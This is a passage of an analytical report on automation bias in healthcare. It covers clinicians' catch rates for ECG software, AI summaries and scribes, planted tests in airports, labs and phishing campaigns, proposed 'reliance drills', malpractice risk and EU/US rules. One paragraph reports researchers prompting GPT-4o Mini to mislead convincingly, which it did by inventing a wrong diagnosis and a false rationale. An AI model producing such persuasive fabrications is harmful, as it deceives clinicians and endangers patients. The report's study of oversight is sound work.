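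That gain is substantial, given that planted errors had lowered scores by 12 to 14 points in the first trial. If it is an average over all six vignettes and the nudge didn't affect scores on the three with correct advice, scores on the three with errors rose by about 15 points. They rose by more if red lights also led physicians to reject some correct advice, because the gain on the vignettes with errors would then have had to offset that loss. The combined score can't separate these two effects, or show how much the accuracy anchor contributed. The traffic light probably contributed more, because only it distinguished one recommendation from another.

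The three models act as second readers, and their value depends on whether they make different mistakes from the AI they check. Planted errors are an easy test of this because when a researcher replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the original model did not make that error and other models probably would not either. Natural errors tend to fall on hard cases, where several models may make the same mistake and so approve a wrong answer.

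A wrong green light could leave a physician worse off than no rating. Suppose she catches 40% of errors without a rating, 70% of those with a red light and 20% of those with a green light, because green reassures her. If *f* is the share of errors that get a red light, her catch rate is:

70% × *f* + 20% × (1 − *f*)

She catches 60% of errors if the rating flags 80% of them, but only 35% if it flags 30%. The rating helps only if it flags more than 40% of the errors.

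Red lights on correct recommendations are also a problem, and a larger one as the AI improves. Suppose the rating gives a red light to 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are on wrong recommendations. When 2% are wrong, only 14% are, and a physician who keeps finding that the flagged recommendations are correct may stop checking them. A trial could measure both problems by deliberately giving green lights to some wrong recommendations and red lights to some correct ones.

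## Records from working hospitals and planted tests in live work

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and they usually see a wrong answer every few cases. In ordinary care, the aid's errors are real rather than planted, and the clinician's decision goes into the patient's record. Researchers can later use those records to work out where the aid was wrong and what the clinician did about it.

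### Wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Physicians often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) checked how often ECG software wrongly diagnosed the condition at 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden. Experienced ECG readers reviewed the traces of all 988 adults for whom the software had reported atrial fibrillation, or the related rhythm atrial flutter, in the first half of 2016.

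The software was wrong for 89 patients, or 9%. For 77 of them, the researchers could find the primary care physician's reading. In 36 of those cases (47%), the physician had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Twelve patients started taking anticoagulants they did not need. None of the 12 had a major bleed on record, and five later received a correct diagnosis.

Extra heartbeats, which make a normal rhythm irregular, caused about half of the software's errors. A physician reading alone might also have mistaken some of these traces for atrial fibrillation, so the software did not necessarily cause all 36 mistakes. Nobody read the same traces without the software's diagnosis, so we don't know how many of the mistakes physicians would have made anyway.

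In nine cases the physician consulted a cardiologist, and all nine patients got the right diagnosis. If those nine are among the 41 corrected cases, the primary care physicians corrected 32 of the other 68 errors on their own. But a physician who asks for a second opinion probably already doubts the software, so she deserves some of the credit for those nine.

Two hospital studies found fewer uncorrected errors. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) covered patients whom the software had wrongly labelled as having atrial fibrillation. *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) also included cases the software had missed.

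| Study | Errors examined | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lindow and colleagues | False diagnoses in 77 primary care patients | 47% |
| Bogun and colleagues | False diagnoses in 382 hospital patients | 24% |
| Bae and colleagues | 98 false and 119 missed diagnoses on hospital ECGs | 8% |

The 8% is low partly because Bae and colleagues counted an error as corrected if the software read a repeat ECG correctly, so physicians did not catch all of the other 92%. Hospital physicians may also be better at reading ECGs than primary care physicians, who have to cover a wider range of medicine.

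An uncorrected error often led to treatment. Of the 92 patients in the study by Bogun and colleagues whose physician had not corrected the software's error, 39 received inappropriate drugs, and 43 left with a false diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation. Lindow and colleagues point out that such a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient and can influence later care.

Physicians at work seem to have caught more errors than physicians in at least one experiment. When Hillson gave physicians written cases in 1995, two of the ECGs came with a wrong computer reading of the rhythm, and only 24% of the physicians corrected one and 10% the other. Those two traces may have been unusually hard, but the comparison suggests that experiments do not always overstate the catch rate.

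The Swedish study and the one by Bogun and colleagues both started from ECGs that the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so neither could find patients whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed. Bae and colleagues had two cardiologists re-read all 10,279 ECGs they collected, and found more missed diagnoses than false ones. If the ratio was the same in Sweden, where the software was different, there would have been about 108 missed diagnoses among the roughly 12,000 patients whose traces nobody re-read.

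*Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, describes several patients who went untreated for many years because the software had classified their atrial fibrillation as a normal rhythm.

### Summaries and notes drafted by AI

NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, used a staged editing exercise to test AI-written summaries of hospital stays before introducing them. The study (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*) used the records of 100 real admissions, each with one summary by a language model and one by the physicians who had treated the patient. Ten residents edited the summaries without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

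On average, the residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight attending physicians, who are more senior, then compared the edited versions and found the AI-written summaries more complete but less accurate. In 200 comparisons, they judged the physician-written summary more accurate 52 times and the AI-written one 19 times, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight.

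Light editing can mean that a draft is good or that nobody checked it closely. The attending physicians rated the AI drafts as having more errors after editing, which suggests that these drafts needed at least as much correction as the physicians' drafts. But the residents may have checked both equally carefully. If an AI draft started with four errors and a physician's draft with two, and residents caught half of each, the edited AI summary would still contain twice as many errors. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study can't show whether residents checked the AI drafts less closely.

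Small and colleagues list automation bias, the study's design and the way the software worked as possible causes. The models of the time could not process a whole record at once, so the software summarised earlier summaries and often got the order of events wrong. The three-minute limit may also have led to more missed errors than normal work would.

After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The links make false statements quicker to check but help less with omissions, because a missing fact has no link.

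Omissions are a common problem in notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of these tools and related software. They cite estimates that 1.47% of sentences in draft notes were hallucinations, unsupported by the source, and that the drafts left out relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

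At these rates, a 25-sentence draft note from a 150-sentence consultation transcript would contain, on average, 0.16 serious hallucinations and 0.86 serious omissions. A clinician who carefully checked every sentence in the note would therefore still miss most of the serious errors.

Human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% in one study cited by O'Kane and colleagues. The physicians in Biro's simulation did much worse with drafted replies. The type of error could explain part of the difference. Speech recognition can produce a wrong word that makes the sentence absurd, as when one system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A language model's errors usually fit the text around them, and serious errors survived review in simulations with AI scribes.

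Careful review also takes time. Clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, while the NYU Langone residents had 3 minutes.

### A trial that found no change in physicians' notes

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in live care and did not find it (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Their randomised trial included 2,069 patients and caregivers who each saw one of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds first described the problem to a chatbot, which wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists looked at the report for an average of 15 seconds before the consultation. For the other patients, the report contained only age and sex.

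Consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own (3.1 minutes compared with 4.4). To check whether physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a physician's note whether the patient had used the chatbot. They used 876 notes, 576 of them from patients who had used it.

The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its "chatbot" labels that were right with the share of chatbot notes it found, was 0.57. This was no better than chance, since tossing a coin for each note would also give about 0.57 with this mix of notes. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues call the classifier's failure "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

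It is good evidence against wholesale copying, which would have left similar wording in many notes. But the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone instead of in the record system.

The test could not detect a physician accepting an occasional wrong diagnosis. If the chatbot suggested a wrong diagnosis for 5% of patients and physicians accepted half of these, about 14 of the 576 notes would contain an error caused by the chatbot. Each would read like an ordinary note about a different disease, with the usual number of diagnoses, and the classifier would have almost no chance of finding a pattern. The researchers planted no errors and did not establish which of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong, so the trial has no catch rate.

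Other results suggest the chatbot did have some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said it was useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions. In the chatbot groups, the chatbot's report and the physician's note agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. Most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare, so when physicians did record one, it matched the chatbot's at least 92% of the time.

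The specialists might have agreed with the chatbot so often because its report influenced them or because they and the chatbot were both right. The researchers could have tested this by withholding the chatbot's report from the specialists for some patients. If the specialists' conclusions matched the withheld reports just as often, influence would be an unlikely explanation.

### Why records cannot give a catch rate

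To calculate a catch rate, a hospital has to know how many errors there were to catch. Suppose its staff correct 40 errors in AI-drafted notes in a month. If the drafts contained 50 errors, the staff caught 80% of them, but if they contained 400, the staff caught 10%. The hospital's log of corrections would be identical in both cases, because an unnoticed error looks the same in the record as a correct statement.

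Incident reports have the same problem. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, an American hospital system, describes a feature for reporting safety problems that involve AI. Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" because staff may notice that something went wrong without connecting it to the AI. Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI oversight at Duke Health, says many health systems have no consistent way to trace a safety event to a specific AI system.

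A hospital can estimate the missing number by having experts re-check a random sample of outputs, as the ECG researchers did for traces with a particular label. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, checking 1,000 will find about ten errors. If staff caught five of those ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

Even an expert can't identify some errors if no record remains to check against. An ECG trace stays on file, but the recording may be the only full account of what a patient said, and O'Kane and colleagues say automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deleting the recording protects the patient's privacy, but it also means nobody can later find out what an AI scribe left out.

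Planted errors avoid these problems. Airports, clinical laboratories and hospital security teams already plant tests in live work, though not to measure automation bias.

### Fictitious weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it had inserted a weapon. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image, in case the bag also contains a real prohibited item.

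The screener's score is her hit rate, the share of fictitious weapons she reports. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether that score means anything. They analysed about 1.2 million fictitious weapons shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. One question was how many a screener has to see before her score reflects skill more than luck. Researchers express this as reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of:

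*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A screener's score based on about 100 fictitious weapons had a reliability of 0.7, if the weapons were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average. When a score has consequences for the person, the usual advice is to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9. By the formula, 0.8 takes about 170 weapons and 0.9 about 390. At this airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a fictitious weapon, a screener would have to inspect roughly 6,000 bags to reach 0.8. By comparison, Gaube and colleagues labelled physicians "susceptible" after two wrong diagnoses each.

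An earlier study, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), also recommended collecting a lot of data before judging individuals. It found cabin baggage scores too unreliable for that purpose, possibly because screeners detected nearly all of the weapons.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fictitious weapons were also more likely to catch the real items. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

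This result supports using the programme to measure screeners' performance, but it does not show that the programme improves it. Airports hope it will, because it gives screeners feedback and shows them weapons more often, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. The study had no comparison group, because every screener in it worked with fictitious weapons.

Some of the fictitious weapons are also easy to recognise as tests. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one international airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A screener could learn to spot the odd edges that the software leaves around an inserted weapon, which would raise her score without making her better at finding real weapons.

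Familiarity is probably a smaller problem at the airport they studied. Its two image libraries each contained about 250 items seen from four angles, and the average screener saw about 1,650 fictitious weapons in four years. That works out to about three viewings per item, or fewer because the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

Someone who rejects everything gets a perfect hit rate and a perfect score on relative self-reliance. An airport screener who did this would soon be noticed because of the unnecessary searches and long queues, but a clinician who rejected every AI suggestion would be harder to notice.

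Live tests can cover long periods of real work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of threat image projection in which hit rates fell by 2% after ten minutes under high workload, then faster as the shift went on. The screeners were searching images, not judging an aid's advice, so the study is evidence about sustained attention rather than automation bias. Still, it suggests that clinicians who review many AI outputs in a row could become less accurate within minutes.

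### Test samples in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories also receive planted samples, but they know which ones are planted. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories that perform anything beyond simple tests to take part in proficiency testing. For most regulated tests, an outside programme sends five samples three times a year without disclosing their values. The programme accepts each result that is close enough to the target value. Four acceptable results out of five are usually enough to pass, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to perform the test.

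With so few samples, a poor laboratory can easily pass. One that gets each sample right 80% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least four out of five right. Passing several rounds in a row is therefore much stronger evidence of quality than passing one.

Laboratories can recognise the samples and so can give them special treatment, such as assigning the best technician or repeating the measurement, but the rules forbid this. Staff must process the samples with the normal workload and test them as many times as they would a patient's sample. They may not send the samples to another laboratory or compare results before the deadline.

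Researchers can measure the effect of special treatment by disguising test samples as ordinary ones. In a US Centers for Disease Control study published in 1985, methadone clinics sent prepared urine samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories as if they came from patients. The laboratories missed many of the drugs, and the researchers concluded that staff took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Evans and colleagues found a similar gap between radiologists' normal screening and their laboratory session.

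Programmes often add preservatives to blood samples or process them so that they survive shipping, and some instruments then measure them differently from fresh blood. A laboratory can therefore fail on a test sample even though its results for patients are accurate.

It is hard to tell how much proficiency testing improves patients' results. American laboratories' failure rates fell after the rules expanded to cover small laboratories, but instruments improved over the same period. Participation is also compulsory, so there is no similar group of untested laboratories for comparison.

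### Simulated phishing emails in a hospital

Hospitals send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. An employee who clicks the link usually lands on a page that explains the mistake. The hospital counts how many people clicked.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested whether this training works at UC San Diego Health. They sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly campaigns in 2023, and randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw one of four kinds of training, which differed in whether it was interactive and whether it discussed the email they had just fallen for. Those in the fifth group saw only an error page.

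Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

The content of the email mattered far more than the training:

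| Subject of the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

A hospital that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Dameff, a co-author of the study, said in a conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (2025), "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" Ho and colleagues suggest that such differences between emails could explain why some earlier studies without a control group reported larger benefits.

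The training did so little partly because few people took it in. Only employees who clicked saw the training page. More than half of the visits to it lasted less than ten seconds, and employees formally completed the training in only 24% of cases. By contrast, the students who learned from missed alarms in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues got feedback after every practice unit and had no other work waiting.

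People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking in later campaigns than people who saw such training but didn't complete it. This may be partly because conscientious people are more likely to finish the training and less likely to click. However, people who completed the static version did no better later, which is some evidence that the interactive content itself helped.

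A single test does little to identify who is vulnerable. By the eighth campaign, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The average click rate was about 12%, so if everyone had been equally likely to click, nearly two-thirds would have clicked at least once in eight emails. The actual share was lower, so some employees were evidently more careful than others, but most of those who avoided one email could still fall for a later one.

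A low click rate could also hide differences in what people did next. The researchers did not measure whether employees reported the emails, although a quick report can protect everyone else. They also did not test whether the people who clicked would have entered a password.

The hospital had to exempt the test emails from its security filters, which might have blocked them or followed the links automatically. When it set up the exemption incorrectly, filters quarantined nearly all the emails sent to some control groups, and the researchers had to discard those data. The click rates measure how staff respond to emails that reach them. Real phishing emails get no exemption, so attackers would probably get fewer clicks with the same messages.

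## Drills for staff who review AI outputs

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed planting errors in AI advice during live work, much as hospitals send staff fake phishing emails. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately worsens an AI system's output and records whether the user follows it anyway. The researchers intend the drill to detect over-reliance, which they define as trying to follow AI advice on a problem the person would solve better alone.

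### How a reliance drill would work

Hunter and colleagues' main example is an AI system that drafts doctors' replies to patients. The investigators first choose what kind of error to plant. Small medical mistakes can hurt patients, so in this example they would plant small but important errors. In work where speed matters as much as accuracy, they would plant only errors bad enough to outweigh the time the AI saves.

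In the proposed drills, the AI would add wrong medical information to perhaps one of every thousand emails, and the hospital would flag any doctor who tried to send an altered email. To limit the risk, the email system could stop doctors from sending anything during a drill. Most patient messages are not urgent, and a doctor could suspend the drills when a message is.

Afterwards, the investigators check for harm and hold a debriefing, partly to make sure that doctors have not become too sceptical of the AI. Doctors who miss an error first get a warning, then a training course if they keep missing errors. If many doctors miss errors, the hospital could add other safeguards or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

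The AI can produce the planted errors itself. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini an exam question it usually answered correctly, about a heart sound that suggests a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When they instructed it to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, it gave a narrowed valve as the cause and made up a reason.

Making up errors for a drill takes little work, but an error designed to persuade may be harder to catch than an accidental one. Reusing the tool's own past errors avoids this problem. However, the errors staff have already reported are probably too easy to catch, because somebody noticed them, so the hospital would have to find others by auditing random drafts.

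A drill also does not fully measure over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, because it doesn't show what the doctor would have written without the AI draft. Hunter and colleagues assume that doctors generally give patients accurate information. That assumption is reasonable when the error is a wrong dose, but less so when it involves a rare emergency. A hospital could estimate how accurate doctors are on their own by sending some of them similar messages with no draft attached.

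The paper proposes a trial but reports no results. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, either alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and a drill. In the drill, students would get wrong advice on one or two questions that did not count, followed by feedback. Such a trial could show whether the feedback made students more careful for the rest of the hour and whether they began to reject good advice, but not whether the effect would last for months.

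No hospital appears to have published results from a reliance drill since then. The closest evidence is still the Berlin simulator experiment, in which practising with missed alarms helped students notice later misses but did not stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

### What a year of drills can show

Suppose a doctor reviews 4,400 drafts a year (20 a day for 220 days). If one draft in every thousand contains a planted error, she will see about four a year. If she catches three of four, her catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, which is too wide to tell whether she tends to miss most errors or catch nearly all of them.

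Flagging every doctor who misses an error would therefore punish many doctors for bad luck. If each doctor saw four planted errors, the hospital would flag 34% of doctors who catch 90% of errors on average, and would fail to flag 6% of those who catch only half. In a department of 50 doctors who all catch 90% on average, about 17 would get a warning, and a mostly different group would get one the next year.

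For comparison, an airport screener had to be tested on about 170 fictitious weapons before her score was reliable enough to have consequences for her. At this rate of planting, a doctor would take nearly 39 years to encounter that many planted errors.

A department's score is much more informative. Fifty such doctors would meet about 220 planted errors a year. If they caught 143, or 65%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a department that catches most errors from one that misses most. The score is less useful for judging a new training course, because the hospital could reliably detect only a change of about 13 points or more from one year to the next.

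These margins assume that misses are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the hospital uses only ten different errors, about 22 times each, and their catch rates typically differ from the average by 20 points. The margin then grows from 6 points to about 14, because the score depends heavily on which ten errors the hospital chose. Doctors may also warn each other about an error they have seen. Writing a larger set of errors helps with both problems.

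### Why planting more errors can backfire

A hospital that wants to score individual doctors could plant an error in one of every 50 drafts. Each doctor would then see 88 planted errors a year, enough to estimate a catch rate of 65% to within about 10 percentage points.

But if the AI's own error rate is one in a thousand, the doctor now meets errors 21 times as often as she would without the drill, which will probably lead her to catch a larger share of them. If her odds of catching an error tripled, as the radiologists' odds of finding a cancer did in the laboratory, a doctor who normally catches 65% of errors would catch about 85% during the drill. That 20-point bias would be twice the margin of error, so the extra precision would be of little use.

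A large hospital system can avoid this trade-off by including more doctors. Five hundred doctors would meet about 2,200 errors a year at the original rate, which reduces the margin to about 2 points if the errors are varied enough. A system could also measure the effect of the planting rate by randomly assigning some departments to one error in 50 and others to one in a thousand. To reliably detect a difference between catch rates of 65% and 75%, it would need about 75 doctors at the lower planting rate for a year, and more if catch rates vary a lot between departments.

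Planting errors often makes more sense if the hospital mainly wants to keep staff alert. The catch rate will probably fall if the drills stop, so the hospital should not use it to estimate how well staff would do without them.

### How well experiments predict performance at work

Without results from drills, hospitals have to rely on experiments to predict how many AI errors their staff will catch. The two settings differ in ways that mostly make the experimental catch rate too high:

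| | Typical experiment | Drill in live work | Experimental catch rate as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | About 20% to 50% of outputs | About 0.1% planted, plus the AI's own errors | Too high |
| Awareness of being tested | Participants know they are in a study | Staff know that drills happen, but not when | Too high |
| Workload | Usually one task, with few interruptions | Ordinary work | Probably too high, by an unknown amount |
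| Stakes | No patient and no lawsuit | A real patient and possible liability | Too high for false alarms, perhaps too low for false reassurance |
| Length of exposure | Minutes or hours | Months or years | Probably too high |

Awareness affects drills too, since staff who know any draft might be a test will probably read every draft more carefully. A drill therefore predicts error detection better at a hospital that keeps running drills than at one that never has. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose scoring human reviewers at AI companies on whether they catch planted flaws. They caution that such tests plausibly overstate real-world detection.

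The effect of workload probably depends on the type of error, because experiments show clear harm only when people monitor a system for failures. So the forecast is more likely to be too high for a draft that omits an urgent warning than for one that recommends the wrong drug.

Months of good drafts may make a doctor less careful, but she may also learn where the tool tends to fail and check those drafts more closely. She might notice, for example, that it often gets children's doses wrong. Participants in a one-hour experiment have no time to learn such patterns. The loss of vigilance seems likely to matter more when errors are rare, because she then has few errors to learn from.

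### Malpractice risk and disagreement with AI

Real stakes should make clinicians more careful, but they can also make it risky to overrule an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November article for Axios, describes research on this risk from 2025 and March 2026. In the 2025 study, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient depended on what they read about the AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's article:

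| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a stated share of its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

A radiologist who misses a bleed is therefore in a much worse legal position if the AI flagged it. In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it.

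These results suggest that experiments overstate how often clinicians would reject a false alarm at work. A radiologist who thinks an AI's alarm is false can order another scan, with little downside for her, or dismiss the alarm and risk a lawsuit if she is wrong. Participants in an experiment face no such risk. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI is too risky, and that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result.

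The incentives differ when the AI wrongly reports a normal result, because agreeing with it offers a radiologist little protection. Half of the jurors still sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. A radiologist worried about missing something has good reason to search the image herself, and might do so more thoroughly than she would in an experiment. Experiments could therefore understate how often clinicians catch these errors, although low prevalence and fatigue make the errors harder to catch in practice.

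The studies measured jurors' opinions and did not test how doctors behave. The participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case. Doctors may also not know how jurors would react, or may overestimate the danger.

How a hospital organises its work could reduce the risk. In the March 2026 study, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the AI's result already known, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's result may also offer some protection against wrong advice, but a second reading takes time that a busy department may not have.

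### Objections to drills

The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm a patient. Even if the hospital blocks the email, a doctor might act on the draft before pressing "send", for example by changing a prescription or phoning the patient. A colleague might also read the draft in the record. The hospital would have to reveal the error as soon as the doctor approved the draft, acted on it or closed it, and then delete the draft. These safeguards can fail, as the phishing researchers' misconfigured email filters show.

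Hunter and colleagues accept that some work is too dangerous for live drills. Their clearest example is nuclear command and control, where they would allow drills only in a training environment. The same reasoning applies to a tool that advises on emergency treatment. In a simulation, the hospital can plant dangerous errors safely and collect many decisions in an afternoon. But staff will probably catch more errors than they would in routine work, for the same reasons as in an experiment.

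Hospitals could estimate how much simulations overstate catch rates by planting the same low-risk errors in a simulation and in live work and comparing the results. If staff caught 85% in the simulation and 65% at work, hospitals should not be reassured by a simulated catch rate of 85% for more dangerous errors. The gap might be different for dangerous errors, but using it as a guide would be better than assuming there is no gap.

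Drills also involve deceiving staff. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees could become anxious if they might be tricked, and that some might avoid the drills by using unmonitored AI tools from the internet, which would be worse for patients' privacy and safety. A hospital can reduce the deception by telling staff that drills take place, how often, and what happens to the results, and keeping only the timing and content secret. This will probably make staff more alert, but the drills would not stay secret for long anyway, since the first doctor to encounter a planted error would tell her colleagues.

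Staff may also fear blame, which is reasonable when each doctor sees only a few planted errors. A doctor who misses one of four could still be among the most careful in her department. Individual scores might also become evidence in a malpractice suit, giving doctors a strong reason to oppose the programme. Scoring departments instead of people avoids most of this problem, and only the department scores are precise enough to use. A doctor who misses an error can still get private feedback, because she can learn from the mistake even if it is weak evidence about her general performance.

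The hospital would find it somewhat harder to identify the few doctors who approve everything without reading it. It could look for them in other ways, such as checking whether a doctor regularly approves long drafts within a few seconds.

Finally, drills might make staff distrust good advice. Suppose a doctor responds to a drill by spending an extra minute on each of the 4,400 drafts she reviews a year, which adds up to 73 hours. If the AI makes an error in one of every thousand drafts and the extra checking raises her catch rate from 50% to 75%, she catches about one more error a year, or one for every 67 hours of extra checking. That time could be worth spending if the error would have killed someone, but not if it would have sent a patient to the wrong car park.

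A hospital can detect this problem only if it also measures what happens to correct drafts. It could have experts review a sample of the drafts that doctors rejected or heavily rewrote, and count how many were correct. It could also compare the time doctors spend on drafts before and after the drills begin. Hunter and colleagues' proposed trial would make a similar check by comparing students' overall accuracy with and without the drill.

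### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act refers to automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override it.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. AI-enabled medical devices fall under the later date and must also meet existing device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and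 IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

Some hospital tools may fall outside these duties. Under the amendment, an AI feature that only assists users or saves time is not high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A tool that drafts replies to patients is hard to classify because it saves time but can leave out an urgent warning.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness of automation bias alone offers limited protection. The Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for medical AI. At least two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

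US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA explains this criterion partly in terms of automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because users lack the time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption.

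For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from certain standard information. If the same tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the rules would apply.

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, so they don't fully support the FDA's claim about urgency. The policy can still be a sensible precaution because mistakes in urgent care are often irreversible.

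However, the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. For example, a tool for drafting replies handles mostly routine messages, but one of them may describe a blood clot.

The exemption also depends on whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but those who can may not do so. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, methods and known limitations in plain language, and says some may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice. Even people who open the right information can overlook its contents, as many of Manzey's students did. A usability test with planted errors would provide much better evidence of whether clinicians catch mistakes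 than a check that the information is available.

### Whether clinicians should be the safeguard

Some physicians object to making clinicians responsible for catching AI errors. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ), argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. In one example, a doctor judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's judgment could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while rejecting it means more paperwork, a conversation to reassure the patient, and possible liability if the AI was right.

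Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also argue that human vigilance is unreliable, but they suggest ways to design AI systems that would make it more effective.

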